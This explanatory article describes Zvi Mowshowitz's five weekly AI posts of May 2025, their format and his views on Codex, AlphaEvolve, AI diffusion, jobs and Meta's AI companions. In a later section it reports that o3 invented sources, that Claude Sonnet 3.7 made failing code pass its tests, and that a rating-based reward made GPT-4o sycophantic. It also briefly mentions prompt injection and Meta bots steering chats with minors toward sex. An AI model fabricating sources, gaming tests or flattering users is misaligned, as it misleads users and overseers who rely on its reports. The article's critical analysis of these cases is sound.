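# Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI posts of May 2025

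## What were Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI posts of May 2025, and how was each put together?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, has covered artificial intelligence since early 2023, mostly through a long numbered post each Thursday. Each one collects the past week's AI news and his comments on it. He published five in May 2025, #114 to #118. He also published more than a dozen split-off posts that month, each on a single story that had become too long for the roundup.

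Mowshowitz told the podcast host Patrick McKenzie, in *Bet on it*, that he spent roughly ten years playing the card game Magic: The Gathering and writing about it for money. After that he bet on sports, tried to build a personalised medicine company called MetaMed, worked at the trading firm Jane Street and traded cryptocurrency for about a year. In February 2020 he started writing about COVID-19. The posts became weekly, and he found that hundreds of people relied on them so that they could think about the pandemic less. When he finished the series, he joked that weekly AI posts should replace it, and his readers took the suggestion seriously. He says he has worried since about 2007 about existential risk from AI, roughly the chance that it kills everyone or takes control of the future away from humans.

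He still writes in gambling terms. In #117, he described a prediction that AI might double human lifespans by 2030 as a parlay, a bet that pays only if several separate things all happen, and said he would happily bet against it.

Mowshowitz writes far more than he expects anyone to read in full. He told McKenzie that the people who pick and choose from it include some at major AI labs and in national security. In #118 he addressed a product suggestion directly to his "many readers at Anthropic (and Google)". The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *OpenAI Sora, Google Gemini, and Meta with Zvi Mowshowitz* introduces him as an "information hyperprocessor". The series was still running in February 2026. By then he was splitting the weekly post in two, and in *AI #156 Part 2* he marked his top picks in bold and the "highly skippable" sections in italics, and admitted that he was behind.

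### The five posts

| Post | Date in 2025 | Title | Story behind the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| #114 | 1 May | Liars, Sycophants and Cheaters | The bad habits of three leading AI models |
| #115 | 8 May | The Evil Applications Division | OpenAI's new division for consumer products |
| #116 | 15 May | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | A forthcoming book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares |
| #117 | 22 May | OpenAI Buys Device Maker IO | OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of the designer Jony Ive's company |
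| #118 | 29 May | Claude Ascendant | Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 |

The podcast feed *LessWrong (30+ Karma)* (2025), which carries audio readings of posts, dates #117 to 22 May, and its reading of that post lasts about two hours. The aggregator Bored Reading (2025) dates #115 to 8 May. The other three dates follow from the Thursday schedule.

A post's title is a poor guide to its contents. The title of #117 is about OpenAI's purchase of IO, but the post gives the purchase one paragraph, deep in a section on money, and gives a small data centre project in Malaysia several pages. #116 takes its title from a book but also covers AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms.

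### The recurring sections

*AI #117* sorts the week's AI news under thirty headings, in an order regular readers would know. The headings run from AI's current uses to whether it will kill people, and end with jokes.

The post opens with two sections, "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility". Mundane utility is his phrase for the ordinary practical usefulness of current AI systems. The successes that week included a 20% improvement in European weather forecasts on key indicators. The failures included a paper on AI by a former MIT student. MIT had just declared that it had no confidence in the paper's data, and Mowshowitz told readers to reverse any changes the paper had made to their beliefs. Next, "Huh, Upgrades" lists product changes, and "On Your Marks" covers benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. "Choose Your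 Fighter" is about which model to use for what. In May he favored OpenAI's o3 for nearly everything, until he went back to Claude with Opus 4 at the end of the month.

The next group of sections covers AI's effects on people who may not have asked for it. "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" collects fakes, scams and spam. "Copyright Confrontation" covers the dispute between artists and AI companies, and "They Took Our Jobs" covers employment. The jobs section of #117 has a good example of his commentary. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie had found that accountants with AI moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to more valuable tasks, and that weekly client support rose 55%. Mowshowitz used fixed costs to explain how such a small shift in time could go with such a large rise in support. When routine work fills most of the week, a small cut in it greatly increases the share of time left for other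 work. Someone with 32 hours of routine and 8 hours of real work who saves four hours of routine can do 50% more real work.

"Show Me the Money" covers investment, and "Quiet Speculations" covers forecasts. "The Quest for Sane Regulations" covers law and policy, including chip exports, and "The Mask Comes Off" follows OpenAI's attempt to restructure. Smaller sections cover interviews, job openings and grants, and jailbreaks, which are tricks users employ to get models to ignore their safeguards.

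Most of the last third is about the dangers of AI. "Rhetorical Innovation" covers how people argue over AI risk. "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult" covers the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" covers newly worried people, in this case two evangelical Christians with an open letter. #117 has no separate section for people who are not worried, but their views appear in the argumentative sections, each with a rebuttal.

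The two utility sections recur in all five posts of May. "Huh, Upgrades", "On Your Marks", "Choose Your Fighter" and "Deepfaketown" appear in #115, #117 and #118, and *AI #125*, from July, still has the sections on rhetoric and alignment. Mowshowitz invented other headings for one story and then dropped them. "Much Ado About Malaysia" and "Vance on AI" appear only in #117, "Take a Wild Geoguessr" (on o3's ability to work out where someone took a photograph) only in #115, and "How to Be a Good Claude" only in #116.

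Each heading in the contents list has a one-line description, usually a joke, that can mislead new readers. The one for "Copyright Confrontation", "A bunch of absolute losers", quotes Elton John on the British government, but it reads like Mowshowitz's own insult.

### How a story leaves the weekly post

A story that grows too long for its section becomes a split-off post, usually earlier in the same week, and the next weekly post links back to it. The weekly posts of May point to at least fourteen:

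- Before #115: OpenAI's statement that its nonprofit would keep control of the company; Mark Zuckerberg's plans for AI companions, chatbots that serve as friends or partners; OpenAI's account of why its GPT-4o model had turned sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them against the evidence; and the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.
- Before #116: a Senate hearing on AI; the arguments over the AI diffusion rule, the Biden administration's limits on exporting advanced chips; and students who cheat with AI.
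- Before #117: Google's I/O conference; OpenAI's coding agent Codex; the habit that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had developed of bringing up South Africa unprompted; and the American deal to sell chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.
- Before #118: two reviews of Claude 4, one on safety and one on usefulness, and a lighter post on Google's video generator Veo 3.

Time, as well as length, affected which topics got their own posts. Mowshowitz opened #117 by explaining that he had a three o'clock cinema ticket and no time to split anything else off, which is presumably why Malaysia and his long discussion of an interview with Vice President JD Vance stayed in the weekly post. Topics that did get their own posts could still appear in the weekly ones. "Codex of Ultimate Vibing" and "Regarding South Africa" both reappear in #117 as short sections covering reactions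 that came in after the main post. He wrote the post on cheating as a standing reference, and its title became a heading in #116 and #117.

He holds other stories back. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a new version of its R1 model the night before #118, and he waited a week to cover it so people had time to try it. He had done the same with an update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and his assessment of that update in #116 shows both the strength and the weakness of his method.

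### Quotation and comment: the Gemini update

The basic unit of a weekly post is a quotation followed by Mowshowitz's verdict. The quotation is most often a post from the social network X, with the speaker's name in front, and the verdict may be one word or several paragraphs. Sometimes he quotes a whole argument. In #117, he quoted a lawyer on X who declared that nobody would want humanoid robots at home, followed by replies from eight people, and added that he would be tempted to buy one even if all it could do was dance.

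The Gemini section follows this pattern. Kilpatrick (2025) announced the update for Google on 6 May in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, promising better coding. Mowshowitz began with Google's praise of its own work, including a post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about a gain of 147 Elo points for coding. He then cited a happy user. After that, he noted that the model had gained only 11 points in the overall Arena rankings, told readers to "do the math", and wrote that the update looked like a downgrade for everything except coding.

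Elo ratings come from head-to-head contests in which people compare the work of two models and vote for the better one. The gap between two ratings gives an expected share of wins. Under the standard formula, a model with a 147-point lead is expected to win about 70% of the time, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

His inference would hold if the 147-point rise for coding were part of the 11-point overall rise. If coding made up a fifth of the votes on a single leaderboard, and the overall rating were a weighted average, those gains would mean that the rating for everything else had dropped by about 23 points. Any coding share above roughly 7.5% would imply some drop.

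But the figures come from separate leaderboards. Google's *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro* attributes the 147 to WebDev Arena, where people vote on which model built the more attractive and functional web app. The 11 comes from the general ranking, which uses different prompts and votes. When Google updated the model again in June, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported separate rises of 24 on LMArena, the general ranking, and 35 on WebDev Arena. The figures don't contradict each other, because a model can get much better at web apps and only slightly better at everything else. Mowshowitz's copy of Hassabis's post also names WebDev Arena, in a note in square brackets.

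The 147-point jump is uncertain even as a measure of web apps, because VentureBeat's *Meet the new king of AI coding* gave scores of 1499.95 for the new version and 1278.96 for the old, a jump of 221.

The next quotation supports his conclusion better, because it doesn't rely on Elo ratings. A user named Hasan Can had compared Google's published benchmark scores for the March and May versions and concluded that the new one had got worse in other areas, so the coding gains "didn't come for free". 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro (I/O Edition) with coding upgrades* (2025) confirms the coding gains, reporting that the model rose from 70.4% to 75.6% on LiveCodeBench, a test of code generation. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), the technical summary published with the model, describes "similar performance across a range of capabilities", which leaves room for small losses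 elsewhere. In June, Mowshowitz's *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605* quoted another user, Tim Duffy, who had combined the benchmarks and also found that the May version improved coding at the expense of other areas. Duffy thought the June version had reversed this.

So he was probably right that something had slipped, though the slip looks modest and his arithmetic was not evidence for it. He also objected that Google was automatically sending everyone who asked for the March model to the May one. That objection doesn't depend on his arithmetic, because a developer who had tuned a product to the old model would get a different one without warning, whether or not it was better.

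### What the form costs

Relying on X lets Mowshowitz cover news quickly, but it also skews the posts. The people he quotes are disproportionately programmers, investors, lab employees and others who already spend much of their time arguing about AI, and their first impressions of a new model are anecdotes. He sometimes corrects for this. In #116 he dismissed the votes for xAI in a poll on the leading labs because the poll was held on Musk's network. His comments also depend heavily on the material he quotes. In #115, "That's crazy talk, you use o3" makes sense only if the reader knows he is responding to a picture of a doctor with ChatGPT open on the screen.

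Writing to a weekly deadline has drawbacks. #117 went out a few hours before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, so it mentions only that a livestream was coming. The Malaysia section mostly discusses the significance of a government project using 3,000 chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Mowshowitz kept that argument even though he reports near the end of the section that the official's office had withdrawn her remarks about Huawei. Small errors also get through, such as the misspelling of New York Times reporter Cade Metz's first name as "Cate" throughout.

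Metz's attribution line also reads "NYT, The Worst, also wrong", so readers see the verdict before any of the article. Mowshowitz is open about his views on AI risk. In #116 he asked readers to preorder Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in his later *Book Review* he accepted the title's claim with "probably" added before "dies". Readers always know where he stands, which isn't true of many news roundups, but they see his opponents in excerpts he chose. His views of individuals are less predictable than this suggests. In #117 he praises Vance for thinking seriously about AI but mocks what he said about truck drivers. He also criticizes an ally, the AI researcher David Krueger, who had called it a fantasy to race ahead and pause only when superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, was very close. Mowshowitz replied that pausing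 any earlier might be a fantasy too.

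## What did he think Codex and AlphaEvolve showed about the pace of AI?

In mid-May 2025, OpenAI released its coding agent Codex, and Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. Mowshowitz thought Codex's model was excellent but the product was awkward. He saw AlphaEvolve as a possible early sign of AI speeding up its own development. He expected AI to change research and employment much sooner than the critics he argued with did.

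### Codex

Codex is an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The first version ran on OpenAI's servers. A user connected a code repository and described a job, such as fixing a bug. Codex copied the code into a sealed-off workspace, where it edited and tested the code for up to half an hour. It returned its changes with logs and test results, and the user could accept the changes or ask for revisions. A user could run many jobs at once. The underlying model was a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further on real programming tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

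Early users of Codex were impressed. The reviewer for Every's *Vibe Check* (2025), published on 16 May, had already used it to add a feature to the company's email assistant. A user quoted in *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing* had moved an old project from Python 2.7 to 3.11 in twelve minutes, plus a few minutes of repairs. Mowshowitz was more reserved, because he thought that rival agents were faster and needed less supervision, and that Codex suited expert programmers with a lot of work to hand over. He also warned that OpenAI was picking out and amplifying the praise. Some of the praise he quoted was unreliable too, according to one commenter, who told readers to ignore the most enthusiastic user because the account had earlier spread a story about a secret OpenAI breakthrough.

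He didn't think the price of $200 a month should put employers off. The yearly total of $2,400 is 2.4% of a $100,000 salary, so a small gain in a programmer's output would cover it. Reliability worried him more. OpenAI had trained the model to report when it couldn't finish a task, which it did correctly 85% of the time, up from 15%. Mowshowitz called the improvement a big help but said 85% was still too low for an agent meant to work unsupervised.

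In #117, Mowshowitz strongly agreed with two complaints from a user named Diamond Bishop. Codex had no internet access while it worked, which made a lot of testing impossible. It also did the whole job on its own and returned it through GitHub, so the programmer couldn't fix things in an editor along the way. Mowshowitz said this made sense only if you assumed the work would come back right, which he called "a terrible assumption". A month later, ezyang (2025) still had to set up a sealed environment for Codex before building a charting tool with it.

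The lack of internet access served to protect Codex from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to hijack an agent. Mowshowitz had credited OpenAI for this in his first post. OpenAI made internet access optional in June 2025 and left it off by default, which was roughly what Bishop had asked for. In August it released an extension that put Codex inside code editors and let users move jobs between the cloud and their own machines. By 2026, a single developer could direct one Codex agent for three days and produce a basic web browser in 20,000 lines of code, as Willison (2026) recounts in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. Mowshowitz had correctly predicted that the missing features would be easy to add.

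### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that copies natural selection, with computer programs in place of organisms:

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function that can rate any version automatically.
2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier version from its database and shows it to language models, along with other versions and their scores.
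3. The models write a change to the code. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many quick suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies fewer, better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new version and scores it. It can start with easy tests, so that weak versions drop out cheaply.
5. Promising versions go into the database, which keeps some variety as well as the top scorers, so that later rounds can combine different ideas.

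The scoring function catches the models' mistakes, because bad suggestions score badly. It also limits the system to problems whose solutions a computer can score, which rules out any that need a laboratory experiment.

The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the gains were small, such as moving the best known bound for a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Others were easier to see. AlphaEvolve found a way to fit twelve hexagons with sides of length 1 inside a larger hexagon with sides of 3.942, where the previous best was 4.

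AlphaEvolve's most famous result is in matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing time in AI. Multiplying two 2×2 grids of numbers by the school method takes 8 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7, though it requires extra additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so the school method takes 8 × 8 = 64 multiplications, and Strassen's method, applied twice, takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

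Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. Each time the matrix gets four times wider, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 48 instead of 49. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix, the method is applied at six levels, which reduces the number of multiplications by about 12%.

AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so the method saves nothing on a single pair of ordinary 4×4 matrices. Other methods already used fewer than 49 multiplications, but they don't work on matrices of matrices. In 2022, DeepMind had found a method with 47 for arithmetic that has only 0 and 1 and in which 1 + 1 = 0. Within weeks of the AlphaEvolve announcement, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic turned its result into a 48-multiplication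 method that doesn't need complex numbers.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. According to Google Cloud, it sped up an important kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Those figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time. Better scheduling also recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

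### Was it "happening"?

Mowshowitz wrote in #116 that AlphaEvolve "seems suspiciously like the early stages of it happening", where "it" meant AI improving AI, with each generation helping to build a better one. A week later he called the system very important as a proof of concept, even if it hadn't yet done anything important itself. The 1% cut in training time fits that more modest description, since it would take about seventy such cuts in a row to halve training time.

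On LessWrong, where the weekly posts also appear, a commenter under #116 argued that even this gave AlphaEvolve too much credit. For many of the mathematical problems, the language models had written search programs that then found the answers. The commenter considered this an improvement in tools for finding innovations, which is different from innovating, and easier. In the matrix work, the models had swapped one standard optimizer for a newer variant, adjusted settings, added random noise and penalized answers that weren't close to whole or half numbers. The commenter thought these changes might be fairly obvious, and suspected that much of the gain came from giving automatic search more computing power. Google had also been using the system for a year, with no sign of research speeding up dramatically. Others replied that an improvement on a 1969 record counts however it was achieved,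 and that the models involved were already a generation old.

Novikov and colleagues call the same changes "highly non-trivial" and report that the changes required fifteen rounds of successful edits. That is evidence of persistence more than originality. The commenter's description of how the system works is accurate, but the suspicion about computing power was weaker, and the commenter conceded that DeepMind's comparisons ruled it out in at least two cases.

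The best later evidence is *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and mostly had it write search programs, as the commenter had said. They acknowledged that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. On one easy problem, a cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder one, about Nikodym sets, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions, so the model's quality mattered as well as the amount of searching.

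The same team also asked AlphaEvolve for programs that would solve a problem at every size, whereas a search program finds one answer at one size. A general program has to capture a pattern, so writing one is much closer to having an idea than finding a single answer is. One of these programs, for the Nikodym problem, inspired a new paper by Tao. Another gave a general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. Two other Google systems then worked on that construction. Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

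The amount of human work varied. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, while *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference probably comes from the problems, since a well-known mathematical question usually has a defined goal already. The method was easy to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

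AI has also made progress on problems that have no score to optimize. Georgiev and colleagues note that Deep Think and a model from OpenAI both performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where entrants write proofs. Olympiad problems have known solutions, though, so these results show skill at proving things more than innovation. The Nikodym and Kakeya constructions are better evidence against the commenter, because they gave mathematicians something new to work with. Neither shows AI improving AI, which is what Mowshowitz meant by "it". AlphaEvolve's main evidence for that is still the 1% saving in training time. The commenter described most of the system's work correctly and left open the possibility that other advances would turn language models into innovators.

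### Would research run short of computing power?

AI systems that took over AI research might still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. In #117, Mowshowitz discussed a disagreement about this between the research group Epoch AI and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. As he summarized it, Epoch thought computing power would hold progress back because some of the most important past inventions had depended on it. Its examples were the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and two later techniques that make transformers more efficient. Greenblatt replied that researchers had first tested all three at small scale.

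The two claims are compatible, since an invention can help mainly in huge models and still show promise in a small one. The usefulness of small tests depends on how often they identify the right ideas, because every wrong pick wastes an expensive large run. Mowshowitz sided with Greenblatt, arguing that a superintelligence could surely design small experiments good enough to choose between promising ideas. He added that o3's output mostly agreed, which is weak support. His argument also assumes the superintelligence that the research is supposed to produce, so it applies less to systems that are only as good as human researchers.

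The models of May 2025 had a more basic limit, the length of the tasks they could handle. In the same post, Mowshowitz quoted Thomas Kwa, who was extending a chart of AI progress by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Kwa estimated that AI could handle software tasks that took a person about an hour and a half, and said that this length was doubling every four to seven months. At that pace it would reach 5 to 12 hours a year later. On tasks that involved operating a computer, the length was about a hundred times shorter than in other fields. Kwa guessed that models were good at taking in a lot of information but bad at acting coherently. If he was right, more computing power for experiments wouldn't have been enough to automate research at that point, whichever side was right about the longer run.

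### The argument over diffusion

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepts that AI will keep improving but expects its effects to come slowly. He argues that technologies take time to spread through the economy after they are invented, a process called diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor distinguished three stages: inventing AI methods, building products, and people and organizations adopting those products. They argued that each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital or a bank can't reorganize itself just because a better model has come out. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, published on 1 May 2025, they applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. They argued that AGI has no threshold like that of a nuclear bomb, which either works or doesn't, and that its effects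 would take decades to spread.

Mowshowitz replied in #115 that slow diffusion is "a property of the particular circumstances", not a law of nature. He argued that some technologies spread in months and that AI, unlike electricity, would help with its own adoption. He wrote that if the armed forces took 25 years to adopt AGI, he wouldn't expect the country to still have armed forces by then. He conceded that there might be no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, but he expected a strong threshold effect once systems were good enough to take over AI research and design robots.

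The two sides disagreed most about what AGI would be like to work with. Kapoor and Narayanan expected that it could still fail badly at many real-world tasks, so organizations would have to build procedures around it, as they do with any tool. Mowshowitz thought a system that failed like that wouldn't be AGI, which he pictured as learning a job the way a new employee does. Part of his case is therefore true by definition, and it doesn't show how quickly the less capable systems that exist will spread.

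He found a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk* between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, more useful. He praised Narayanan for naming evidence that would change his mind about how fast AI would spread. But as Mowshowitz understood him, Narayanan also argued that AI couldn't reliably succeed at running companies, because competing companies would have similar AI. Mowshowitz replied that this was exactly the future he feared, in which every company must hand itself over to AI or lose.

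He also conceded that AI companies' models were well ahead of their products, and that the companies weren't trying very hard to close the gap. That helps explain why diffusion had looked slow until then, and it supports Narayanan's view that products are a separate stage. But Mowshowitz concluded that unused abilities pile up, so their effects may arrive suddenly when someone builds the right product.

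### Jobs

The best evidence for slow diffusion that month was a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. They surveyed workers in eleven occupations in late 2023 and late 2024, and found that chatbots saved an average of 2.8% of working time but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Only 3% to 7% of the gains reached workers' pay, which works out to a raise of between 0.1% and 0.2%.

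In #114, Mowshowitz called the savings only mildly disappointing. The workers had used older models and had usually received no training, and in many of the professions employers' encouragement had roughly doubled chatbot use. "This is what the early part of an exponential looks like", he wrote. These are good reasons to expect bigger savings later, but one survey can't show that growth is exponential, and he got his estimates of the later gains from o3. He also took the small effect on pay as a sign of pressure on the labor market, although he noted that Danish wages might not follow productivity closely.

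The economist Tyler Cowen had asked whether workers who saved time with AI would waste it. Mowshowitz answered in #115 that the 40 minutes a day under discussion was huge, about 8% of working hours. He expected output to rise by much more than 8%, for the same fixed-cost reason he applied to accountants in #117. He thought people might waste some of the time at first, but that they would lose out to people who didn't.

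Mowshowitz didn't expect mass unemployment right away. Micha Kaufman, the chief executive of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, had told his staff that anyone who wasn't exceptional would need a new career within "a matter of months". Mowshowitz replied that this wouldn't happen in 2025 and probably not in 2026. o3 estimated a 5% chance that AI would make more than 30% of Fiverr's own staff redundant within a year, and he found that reasonable. That September, Fiverr announced that it would lay off about 30% of its workforce to become an "AI-first" company. The announcement doesn't prove that AI could do those people's jobs, but it makes 5% look low. Mowshowitz was right, though, about white-collar workers in general.

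Mowshowitz expected AI to cause unemployment later, and in #118 he explained why it might come suddenly. He used the term "shadow jobs" for work that people would like done but that isn't currently worth paying for. People who lose their jobs to AI can move into these, so early AI might even raise employment. But once AI can do the shadow jobs too, displaced workers can no longer move into them, and unemployment climbs quickly. This was also his answer to optimists such as Vance, who pointed out that earlier technologies had created jobs. The theory's weakness is that it's hard to test in time, because it predicts that the job market will look healthy until shortly before unemployment climbs.

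That same week, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and said that companies and governments should stop "sugar coating" it. Mowshowitz thought it was better to give the warning than not, if Amodei believed it. But he complained that Amodei had said nothing about humans losing control of AI and had talked as if nobody could stop a technology that his own company was working hard to build.

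## Why did he object to Zuckerberg's AI companions and OpenAI's product plans?

Mowshowitz had the same worry about both companies. Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its score on some measure, whether or not that gives its makers what they wanted. If the measure is how much people like a chatbot, or how long they spend with it, the chatbot may learn to flatter them or keep them talking. By the spring of 2025, three popular models already had bad habits that he explained this way.

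### Lying, flattery and cheating

In #114, he accused OpenAI's o3 of lying, its GPT-4o of flattery and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 of cheating. o3 invented sources. When Irvin McCullough asked it about the system for intelligence whistleblowers, it cited a memo he had supposedly written for a congressional committee, and gave a staff member's "off-record email" as the source. When Sonnet 3.7 wrote code, it did whatever would make the tests pass and the error messages go away. A program that doesn't work can still pass its tests if someone writes the expected answers into it.

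Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, thought large-scale reinforcement learning had made both o3 and Sonnet 3.7 more capable but also more likely to make things up to "complete" a task. Mowshowitz agreed, and expected the problem to get worse as models improved, because training was creating goals that nobody had intended.

The anecdotes show that o3 made up sources, but not that it learned to do so from its rewards. Gemini 2.5 Pro also complicates the theory, because Mowshowitz said it had none of the three habits even though Google used reinforcement learning too. So developers can apparently limit the damage without giving up the method.

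The best evidence for his explanation came from OpenAI. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April update that made GPT-4o flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

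The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it, but the new reward had trained the model to be liked. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after the rollout finished, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It promised that bad behavior could block future releases even when the numbers looked good. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good report on a system outage.

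Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, showed that testing for sycophancy would have been cheap. As Mowshowitz reported in #116, Adler took less than an hour to adapt an existing set of questions from Anthropic, which checked for 200 possible instances of sycophancy and cost about 25 cents to run. He found that the problem was far from fixed, and that OpenAI might even have overcorrected, because in one test the model always disagreed with the user. Another set of tests, syco-bench, measured four kinds of sycophancy and found that models' scores on them didn't correlate. A company could therefore improve its score on one kind without reducing the others.

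### Zuckerberg's artificial friends

At the end of April 2025, Zuckerberg gave long interviews to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery. He told Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "something like 15". He gave no source for either number. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 38% of American adults said they had five or more close friends and 53% said one to four, so the average is probably higher than he said.

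Zuckerberg's full answer was more guarded than the version that spread online, which presented it as a plan to sell people a dozen artificial friends. He said AI would "probably not" replace contact in person, and that such contact was better when people could have it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, he told Thompson that ideally Meta would connect people with each other, and that AI would add to their friendships. He also thought everyone should have a therapist, and that people without a human one would have an AI. He already saw people using AI to rehearse difficult conversations with a boss or a girlfriend.

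Patel asked how to keep such relationships healthy. Zuckerberg answered that people know what is valuable in their lives, and that anyone who thinks otherwise is usually wrong. He told Thompson that such doubters are wrong nine times out of ten, and regretted having listened to "so-called experts" in the past.

Zuckerberg also explained to Thompson how Meta would make money from AI. A business would name the result it wanted and connect its bank account, and Meta would make the ads, find the customers and measure the sales. AI would also fill people's feeds with personalized content, handle sales by message and eventually recommend products through Meta's own chatbot. The chatbot already drew on what the company knew about each user.

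In *Zuckerberg's Dystopian AI Vision*, Mowshowitz mainly objected to the idea that people's choices show what is good for them. He wrote that the same reasoning would justify heroin, cults and abusive relationships, and would rule out any consumer protection. He agreed that it's usually best to let people do what they want, but not when a highly persuasive AI is shaping what they want. Zuckerberg hadn't said that people are always right, so the comparison with heroin refutes a stronger claim than his. But Zuckerberg didn't explain how Meta would recognize the one case in ten where they're wrong. Meta can't identify it from usage figures, because a person who is hooked and a person who is getting help may both come back every day.

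Mowshowitz disagreed less with Zuckerberg about friendship itself. He tentatively accepted that AI could complement human friends if designed to, for example by helping users meet people and grow closer to them. He asked what would be wrong with an AI that behaved exactly like a good friend who lived far away. But he didn't expect Meta to build that. One user he quoted imagined an AI ending a friendship of many years once it had persuaded the person to buy a particular truck. Mowshowitz thought the AI would stay, because it could keep selling the person things or charge a fee for not leaving.

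At the end of the post, Mowshowitz called all this a "microcosm" of the alignment problem. He understood what Zuckerberg was trying to fix and believed Meta could build AI friends and therapists that helped people, but he thought its targets were "subtly wrong". He also complained that Zuckerberg had accepted the case for superintelligence and then gone back to planning an ordinary business.

### Meta's bots and children

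Just before the interviews, Jeff Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that some of the Meta bots users had created, such as "Submissive Schoolgirl", tried to steer conversations toward sexting. Testers posing as minors could also have sexual conversations with the bots, including Meta's official chatbot. Horwitz also reported that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too slowly on humanlike bots. Mowshowitz did not object to such bots for adults, but Meta had put them in Facebook and Instagram and told parents they were safe for children. Meta dismissed the tests as contrived, but it stopped accounts registered to minors from using its main chatbot for sexual role play.

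In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its bots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were real and removed those passages. The following month, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested companion bots and protected young users. In October, California passed a law that requires companion bot operators to adopt a procedure for users who talk about suicide and lets people harmed by violations sue. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a version with parental controls.

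In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit against Character.AI to go ahead. The plaintiff's 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversation with one of the company's bots. The judge wasn't prepared at that stage to accept the company's argument that the bot's output was protected speech. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 that November and agreed in January 2026 to settle the case.

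### Do companions make people lonelier?

The cases involving children don't show whether companions are bad for adults, and research on that is mixed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) compared talking to an AI companion with talking to a person and with other activities, such as watching YouTube videos. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. In a separate study, people's loneliness fell consistently over a week of using a companion. These results support Zuckerberg, but a week is too short to show whether people start to neglect their friends.

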